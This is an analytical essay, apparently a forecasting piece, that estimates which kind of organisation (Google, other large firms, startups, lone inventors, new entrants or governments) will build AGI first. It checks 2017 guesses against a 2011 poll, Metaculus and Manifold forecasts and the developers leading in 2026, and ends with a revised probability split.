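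However, both studies are poor guides to an independent's chance of building AGI. Jewkes and his colleagues counted university scientists as individuals if they were free to choose their own research, so their figure includes many people whom this section treats separately. They also credited each invention to the person who did the pioneering work, even though that person often needed a company to finish it. Chester Carlson made the first xerographic copy in a rented room in New York in 1938, but the first successful office copier did not go on sale until 1959, after a research institute and a company had spent years developing it. Two professional musicians, Leopold Godowsky and Leopold Mannes, worked out much of the chemistry of Kodachrome colour film on their own and then completed it in Kodak's laboratory.

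Individuals did well with inventions that one person could turn into a working prototype, such as zips, ballpoint pens and copying machines, but no individual built the first nuclear reactor or sent a rocket to the moon. Independent inventors also became less important over time. Individuals received roughly four fifths of American patents in about 1900, but by the 1930s companies were receiving around half.

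The historical rate of 50 percent must therefore be reduced before it applies to AGI. If half of those individual inventors really worked alone, a third of those finished without a large organisation, and AGI is a tenth as suitable for a lone inventor as the average invention in the sample, the rate falls below 1 percent. All three reductions are guesses, and someone who thinks a laptop could run the first AGI should reject the last one.

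### One missing idea, or more computing power

The probability that independents would build AGI first depends mostly on what was still needed to build it in 2017. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought machine learning was the wrong approach altogether, arguing that it finds a function that turns inputs into outputs and that human language does things that don't fit this description.

In the participant's first example, a listener who hears "This is important, pay attention" knows to spend more mental effort on whatever comes next, but a learning program of the time treated all its data as important. In the second, being told that the French word for "word" is "mot" changes how the listener will understand later sentences, including sentences that explain further words in French. The participant compared this to using a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, to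 build a new compiler. A patchwork of learning systems could perhaps imitate both abilities, but the participant expected that to be a dead end and would have bet that AGI would look quite different.

Another participant agreed that neural networks were clumsy at some important problems and wasted computing power, but thought they could still reach AGI by a long route. The participant suggested giving their developers a chance to try.

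The language examples turned out to favour the neural networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, used invented words correctly in new sentences when given their definitions, without further training. Current models also follow instructions about which parts of a document matter most. Both abilities emerged from training a much larger model on far more text, and neither required a separate system.

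This result depended on scale, but it also needed an idea, the transformer, because older designs were much harder to train at that size. The two views therefore partly agree. They differ mainly on how many more ideas of that importance AGI needs, and whether a small group could use one before a large laboratory did.

In a later forum discussion of the second point, one participant accepted that a single missing insight was fairly plausible, but gave an independent person less than a 5 percent chance of being first even then. The large laboratories employ many people to look for such insights all day. There might also be details to work out afterwards, which could take OpenAI a couple of weeks and a person working alone much longer.

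Another participant replied that by this logic startups would never succeed, everyone would still search the web with Yahoo, and Lockheed Martin would have built the first commercially successful reusable rocket. The theory of intelligence was also less settled than rocket engineering, so an outsider had less to learn before contributing. And someone who found the missing insight could keep quiet while working out the details.

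The point about secrecy is sound, since a few months of it could cancel much of a laboratory's advantage. The examples of SpaceX and PageRank are less helpful, because neither involved a person working alone. SpaceX had thousands of employees and large government contracts by the time it reused a rocket, and PageRank came from a university and became important through a company. Both are still good reasons to give startups a substantial share.

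A closer example is ULMFiT, which the same discussion mentioned. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard, who ran a small educational research group, and Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student, showed that a program trained first on general text could then learn a specific language task from very few examples. The two had helped to find one of the most valuable ideas in the field. That June a better-funded team at OpenAI published a more powerful version, the first GPT model, which used a similar two-stage method with a transformer.

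### The 4-to-5-times estimate

Another forum commenter thought a big laboratory was four to five times as likely as a small group or individual to make the final breakthrough to AGI. If nobody else could make it, small groups and individuals would have a 17 to 20 percent chance. The commenter did not find that reassuring, because a lone inventor might tell everyone about the discovery before anybody could consider the consequences.

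The 18 percent figure assumes that small groups and individuals would often win if a missing idea, rather than scale, decided the outcome. Suppose they have only a 1 percent chance if scale decides it. If there is a 30 percent chance that a missing idea decides it, they must win 58 percent of those cases to reach 18 percent overall. If that chance is 50 percent, they must win 35 percent of those cases. Both requirements look high next to the other participant's estimate of under 5 percent, although that estimate was for individuals and left out university groups and startups.

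The comment also doesn't specify when to measure a contender's size. Anthropic was a small group in 2021 and is now one of the largest AI companies. The game programmer John Carmack began working on AGI by himself in 2019 and raised $20 million in 2022 for a company to continue the work. If promising small groups usually attract money before they succeed, a big laboratory will probably be first even when the winning team started small. The ratio should be well above five if size is measured at the moment of success, but it could be much lower if size is measured ten years earlier.

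New evidence should change the ratio only if it is more likely under one view than the other. A clever paper from a university group should hardly change it, because such papers appear constantly and are likely under both views. The same is true when a small developer catches up. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released a model in late 2025 that matched Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), according to Stanford HAI. That is impressive work on efficiency, but Grok 4 was already several months old.

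It would be much more informative if a small group took the lead on a wide range of tasks with a cheap model, and the large laboratories needed at least six months to match it. Suppose this is three times as likely if small contenders will win as if they will not. Seeing it would then reduce the odds in favour of the large laboratories from 4.5:1 to 1.5:1, raising the small contenders' chance from 18 to 40 percent. A long period in which much larger training runs brought almost no improvement would also raise that chance, but by less, because the large laboratories could spend their money looking for the missing idea themselves.

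Evidence against the small contenders is easier to find. Each time a larger model gains an ability that critics had thought would need a new design, as GPT-3 did with invented words, the missing-idea view loses some support. If such a result is three times as likely when the big laboratories will win, the odds in their favour rise from 4.5 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, which leaves the small contenders with about a 7 percent chance. Several such results should not each count in full, because they may all be explained by the fact that neural networks improve with scale.

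## Checking the estimates against forecasts and events

By December 2026 no organisation had a widely accepted claim to have built AGI, so we can't yet check the June 2017 guesses against the result. We can compare them with other forecasts of who will be first and with today's leading developers.

### A conference poll from 2011

The oldest comparable forecast comes from an informal poll of participants at a machine intelligence conference that the Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 people responded, a response rate of about 41 percent.

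The poll was about human-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants had to assume that such a machine was possible and give the probability that each type of organisation would build it first: industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, or "other". These probabilities are shares in the same sense as Google's 50 percent, but for types of organisation rather than single firms.

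Industry, academia and the military or government were the most common answers, with no statistically significant difference among the three. Small groups, open-source projects and other sources were generally rated lower. Sandberg and Bostrom show the answers in a chart but do not state an average for each type. They conclude that a large organisation was more likely to succeed than a small project. The three-tier guess on LessWrong also ranks large organisations above small projects, but it puts professors a tier below the large companies, whereas respondents at the conference rated academia about as highly as industry.

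The poll had only 35 answers, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that participants rated the three types equally. If individual answers typically varied by 20 percentage points, the poll could easily have missed an average gap of five points between industry and academia. It also found no significant difference between the views of philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers, but each of those groups had only six to eight members. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, a post on his blog, Sandberg (as Anders3, 2011) described the participants as a self-selected group and said the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

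The categories were also ambiguous. DeepMind was then a startup a few months old, which a participant could have counted as industry or as a small independent group. A nonprofit like OpenAI would have fitted "small independent group" or "other". Government overlapped with the other categories because, as one participant noted, military AI draws on industry and academia. The survey report adds that a state would presumably take control of any breakthrough that seemed strategically important. A participant who expected a company to make the breakthrough and a government to seize it could therefore have chosen either industry or government.

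### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Two websites have since hosted questions about named companies. Metaculus combines the probabilities that people submit. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of each option serves as its probability.

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025. Metaculus also displays its current forecast beside related questions, so the page for *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* shows the forecast from November 2025, and another copy of that page shows the one from June 2026. The Manifold figures come from *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a market that closes at the end of 2029.

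| | Metaculus, August 2025 | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 78 | 51 | 60 |
| Google | 34.6 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 20 | 24 |
| OpenAI (with Microsoft on Manifold) | 21.2 | 21.5 | 21.6 | 31 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 18.2 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 16 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 26.0 | 25.6 | 18.9 | 33 | 35 |

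None of these forecasts gives Google close to a 50 percent chance, though it is the favourite on Metaculus. The favourite differs between the two sites, and also between markets on Manifold. The Information reported that two Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind, while the one in the table favoured OpenAI and Microsoft.

Anthropic rose almost nine points on Metaculus between November 2025 and June 2026, the largest change of any company. About three quarters of that gain came from the companies outside the top three and most of the rest from Google, while OpenAI's figure hardly changed.

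The race still looks about as concentrated as it did in the three-tier guess, although the contenders have changed. With Google at 50 percent, that guess had an effective number of contenders of 3.8. The June 2026 forecast gives between 4.1 and 4.4, depending on how many organisations share the 18.9 percent assigned to everyone else. The guess had one dominant firm and many minor ones, while the forecast has three strong contenders and a smaller remainder.

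Metaculus also has questions about types of organisation, which are easier to compare with the 2011 poll. By October 2026, 129 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87 percent chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation, and 97 gave an 11 percent chance that it would be part of a government project. In October 2024, 92 forecasters gave universities a 4 percent chance on a similar question by MaxR, *University group develops first AGI*. These were separate yes-or-no questions, so the figures need not add up to 100 percent. They total 102 percent, not counting independent nonprofits.

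Academia's forecast share has therefore fallen from roughly equal to industry's to about a twentieth of it. The forecasters were different each time, so some of the fall may reflect who was answering. But it fits what happened to universities' access to computing power, and the high rating for academia now looks like the clearest mistake in the 2011 poll.

The figure for governments is more puzzling. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme to start in about February 2028. Their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, almost three years later. If governments are about to start spending on that scale, 11 percent looks low. Perhaps forecasters thought such a programme would start too late to catch up, or that the government would pay companies to do the research. In the second case,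 whether the government or the company counts as the developer depends on the wording of the question.

### What these forecasts measure

In the Manifold market, the winner is whoever first reveals AGI to the public through a demonstration, a paper or other evidence that people can check. A laboratory that built AGI and used it privately for a year could lose to a rival that finished later but published at once. The Metaculus question is about who develops AGI first, so the same events could produce different winners on the two sites.

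Manifold's standard for AGI is also demanding. The system must match human professionals in at least 95 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, at salaries up to the median for each job. But a widespread consensus among AI researchers that AGI has arrived would override that test. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what the companies will build and what researchers will agree to call AGI.

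An even bigger complication is what happens if there is no AGI by 2030. The Manifold market then pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so its prices mix two forecasts. Suppose traders thought AGI had a 40 percent chance of arriving in time. If it did, they gave Google a 33 percent chance of being first, and if it didn't, an 18 percent chance of having made the most progress. Google's price should then be:

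0.4 × 33 + 0.6 × 18 = 24 percent

That equals Google's price in November 2025, even though these hypothetical traders nearly agree with Metaculus about Google's chance of being first. The 11-point gap between the two sites could therefore come entirely from the rules.

Mergers cause a similar problem. On Manifold, the organisation that led the core research wins even if another company has bought it, so if Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers then built AGI, Anthropic would win. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* instead gives a merged company's result to its successor. Manifold also lists OpenAI and Microsoft as one option, although Microsoft now develops competing models, so 29 percent is too high for OpenAI alone.

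Some markets have hardly any rules for deciding the outcome. The creator of *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, also on Manifold, promised to settle it by subjective judgement of the models they could access, so bettors had to predict that judgement as well as the state of the race. The market gave OpenAI a 32 percent chance, Google 17 percent and Anthropic 14 percent.

Other markets forecast whether a company will announce AGI. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI during the following year. These odds are useful for predicting what a company will say, but a laboratory might delay announcing AGI after building it or announce it too early. Metaculus had a question on whether a major laboratory would claim AGI in 2025, and none did.

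Few people have answered the questions about who will build AGI first. By October 2026, the Metaculus question on this had 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for its question on when the first general AI system would arrive. The question about who will be first stays open until the end of 2075, so forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right, which gives them little reason to update old forecasts.

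With so few forecasters, newcomers can affect the result. Seventeen joined the Metaculus question between November 2025 and June 2026, while Anthropic's probability rose from 17.7 to 26.4 percent. If the site took a simple average and the original 61 had not changed their forecasts, the newcomers would have had to give Anthropic 58 percent on average. That seems unlikely, so some of the original forecasters probably changed their minds. But Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the newcomers may have counted for more than this calculation assumes.

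Play-money prices are even easier to move. Meta's price on Manifold rose from 1.2 percent in April 2025 to 6 percent in November. Traders may have been responding to Meta's expensive new laboratory, but in such a small market one enthusiastic trader can cause a similar rise. A participant complained in the comments that the market deserved more liquidity, meaning more money to trade against.

An early reading of the Good Judgment Open question gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Chinese organisations 16.67 percent each. That is one sixth, which looks like a starting value from before anybody had made a forecast, so some published figures may not reflect anyone's opinion.

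People may also be basing their AGI predictions on who is ahead at the time. In January 2026, the crowd on Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* gave Google a 41 percent chance of leading a popular chatbot leaderboard ten months later, OpenAI 20 percent and Anthropic 13 percent. The Metaculus forecast for AGI two months earlier had the same order and similar figures. This similarity would be reasonable if AGI were expected within a year or so. Over five or ten years, the two forecasts should differ more because the leaders can change.

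### The lists of 2017 and the leaders of 2026

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The table adds Meta and xAI, the other two laboratories in Nesov's 2025 count, and the three Chinese developers that Good Judgment Open gives as examples of possible leaders.

| Developer | Existed in June 2017? | On the list of 17? | In the GCRI surveys? |
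|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, for DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No, founded in 2021 | No | No |
| Meta | Yes, as Facebook | Yes | Yes, for its CommAI project |
| xAI | No, founded in 2023 | No | No |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Examined, but no AGI project found |
| DeepSeek | No, founded in 2023 | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No, founded in 2023 | No | No |

Four of the eight organisations did not exist in June 2017, so even a perfect list from that month would have missed them. Of the other four, the LessWrong list missed only OpenAI, which had little money, and the surveys missed only Alibaba, which had no visible AGI project. Together they included all four. This supports including every organisation that has either the aim or the means to build AGI, although four cases are not many.

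Alibaba shows how the surveys' rules could miss a future leader. Fitzgerald and colleagues found five laboratories at its research academy, including one for language technology, and described all their work as narrow AI, which was accurate in 2020. Alibaba has since released Qwen, one of the best-known families of downloadable language models. Language research turned out to lead to much more general systems, and a company could pursue it without ever mentioning AGI.

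Fitzgerald and colleagues saw this risk and wrote that if AGI could come from deep learning and related methods, the field would look substantially different from the one they described. All eight developers in the table use deep learning, so the field now looks different. Of the four projects that the surveys classed as large in 2017, DeepMind and OpenAI are still among the leaders, while the two brain-simulation projects did not lead to a competitive AI system.

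The first LessWrong guess matches events well, since every leader so far has come from its group of teams using neural networks. But it named no teams, and its writer put just as many promising teams in the group with other ideas, which has produced no leaders.

Having the right technical approach was not enough either. Real AI, a small Hong Kong company on the original 2017 survey list, researched deep learning because it believed the method could scale up to AGI. A similar bet made OpenAI successful, but Real AI appeared to be inactive by 2020.

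Only three of the 17 organisations on the list are among the eight developers in the table. But at least ten, including Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and IBM, have since trained their own large language models. The prediction that rich technology firms would start working on more general AI was largely right.

People who knew the field made shorter and better lists. Bostrom named four organisations in 2016, and all of them except Baidu belong to developers in the table. The list of 17 also had three that do. Jack Clark listed five AGI efforts in Import AI (2017), including DeepMind and OpenAI, which are among today's top three. Clark had the advantage of working at OpenAI.

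DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade stocks. Someone in the 2011 poll had suggested the finance industry as a source of human-level AI, and the LessWrong list included the hedge fund Bridgewater. Both guesses identified an unlikely type of organisation that did produce a strong developer, although Bridgewater itself did not. An estimator in 2017 could have allowed for this by giving a small share to financial firms as a group, which was much less risky than naming one fund.

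### What the standings can test

The three-tier guess favoured large companies, and whether that was right depends on when we measure the leaders' size. All three leaders are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so large companies are clearly in front. In June 2017, however, only one of them was a large company. Another was a nonprofit with 55 staff, and the third had not been founded. The guess was about organisations that existed in 2017, so size at that time is the fairer test, and by that test large companies have done worse than the guess implied.

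The standings are also good evidence of how many rivals are close together. They contradict both the expectation that a single firm would be far ahead by now and the expectation that there would be dozens of equal competitors. They also give a direct count of new organisations near the front, which the 2017 guesses left out.

Leaderboard standings are much weaker evidence about lone enthusiasts. None of the eight developers is one person working alone, but an enthusiast with a cheap new method might not appear on any leaderboard until shortly before succeeding. Today's standings are a good guide to the winner if AGI comes from making current systems larger and better, but a poor one if it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. How strongly they count against small contenders therefore depends partly on the very question they are being used to answer.

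A ranking on one test is even weaker evidence. Google was first on the chatbot leaderboard on 10 November 2025, and on 2 February 2026 it was also first on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, with a score of 38.3 percent. But in the month before the January reading, the Good Judgment Open crowd had lowered Google's chance of leading the chatbot ranking in November 2026 from 53 percent to 41 percent and raised Anthropic's by five points. A lead that people expect to disappear within a year should hardly change an estimate of who will build AGI.

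Neither the standings at any point in the race nor the arrival of AGI could confirm or refute an estimate that one firm has a 50 percent chance of building AGI first. Suppose one forecaster gives Google a 50 percent chance, another gives it 33 percent, and we start out trusting them equally. If Google wins, the odds that the first forecaster's estimate is the better one rise only to 3 to 2. If Google loses, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of the second. We can't test such estimates properly because that would take many similar races, and there will be only one.

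We can sometimes test the reasons for a share instead. People favoured Google in 2017 because of its computing power, staff and money. It still has all three and is one of the leaders, so those reasons were partly sound. But they also implied that newcomers would find it very hard to catch up, and two have caught up. The LessWrong commenter who thought Google could turn its existing systems into an AGI in under ten years could still be right, because about six months remain.

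### A revised split

With these checks we can update the three-tier guess to December 2026. The version below keeps the tiers of June 2017 so that the changes are easy to see. It counts OpenAI with the professors and startups, and Anthropic with the organisations founded since then. It needs four assumptions, and a reader can change any of them:

1. **Government projects have a 10 percent chance of being first.** This is close to the 11 percent on Metaculus and the 9 percent on Manifold.
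2. **If no government project is first, there is a 75 percent chance that the winner will be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.**
3. **These three have equal chances.** The standings give no strong reason to separate them.
4. **All the others keep their relative weights from the 2017 split.** After the 40 percent reserve for new entrants, those weights were 18 for the nine other large companies, 9 for professors and startups, 3 for lone enthusiasts and 40 for new organisations.

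The second assumption matters most, and history offers a rough check on it. Two of the three projects that Baum named as the largest of 2017 are among today's top three, nine and a half years after the LessWrong thread. If leaders keep their places at that rate, the chance that one of them is still a leader after t years is:

(2/3)^(t / 9.5)

This gives 84 percent for AGI in four years and 77 percent for AGI in six. Bostrom's list gives lower figures, 76 and 66 percent respectively, because only two of his four organisations are among the top three ten years later. These calculations use very few organisations and treat staying at the front as if it meant winning, but 75 percent is still a reasonable middle value.

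The expected date of AGI affects this assumption too. Between June and October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved from December 2032 to November 2030. An earlier date gives newcomers less time to overtake the present leaders, so anyone who accepts the October forecast should raise the 75 percent.

In this calculation, government projects get 10 percent. The three leaders get 75 percent of the remaining 90, or 67.5, which is 22.5 each. Everyone else shares the other 22.5 in the proportions 18, 9, 3 and 40. Professors and startups get 2.9 of it, and adding OpenAI's 22.5 brings their total to 25.4. New organisations get 12.9, and adding Anthropic's 22.5 brings theirs to 35.4.

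The last three columns show the result for three values of the second assumption. The decimals make the arithmetic easier to follow, but none of these figures is accurate to a tenth of a percent.

| Position in June 2017 | Original split | With a reserve for new entrants | Leaders at 50 percent | Leaders at 75 percent | Leaders at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50 | 30 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 27.0 |
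| Nine other large companies | 30 | 18 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Professors and startups, including OpenAI | 15 | 9 | 20.8 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| Lone enthusiasts | 5 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Founded since, including Anthropic | 0 | 40 | 40.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| Government projects | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The public forecasts fit within this range. If the leaders have 90 percent of the total, the three companies have 81 percent between them, which matches the Metaculus forecast in June 2026. If the leaders have 75 percent, the three companies have 67.5 percent, a little more than the 65 percent on Manifold in November 2025.

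The share of organisations founded since 2017 stays between 32 and 41 percent in all three columns. Raising the leaders' chance raises Anthropic's share but lowers that of younger companies such as xAI and DeepSeek and of companies not yet founded, and these changes mostly cancel out. Reserving 40 percent for new entrants would therefore have been a good choice in 2017.

The figure for the nine other large companies varies much more, from about 2 to 12 percent, but even the highest figure is well below the original 30 percent. The higher end is more reasonable if AGI is expected to take another ten years or more, because these firms still have the money to enter the race. The fourth assumption may also make the figure too low if Meta, Microsoft or Amazon is closer to the front than it appears from its public models.

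The share for professors and startups rises from 15 percent to more than 20 percent in every column, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Nobody in 2017 could have justified giving that much to one nonprofit out of the 60 projects in the tier. Giving startups a larger share as a group would have been easier to defend, since it did not require knowing which one would succeed.

Google's figure depends heavily on the third assumption. In June 2026 the Metaculus forecasters gave Google about 41 percent of the leaders' combined share, not a third. Using that proportion raises Google's figure from 22.5 to about 27.5 percent in the middle version. An estimator would have to believe that Google was nearly three times as likely to be first as Anthropic and OpenAI combined to restore the original 50 percent in that version.
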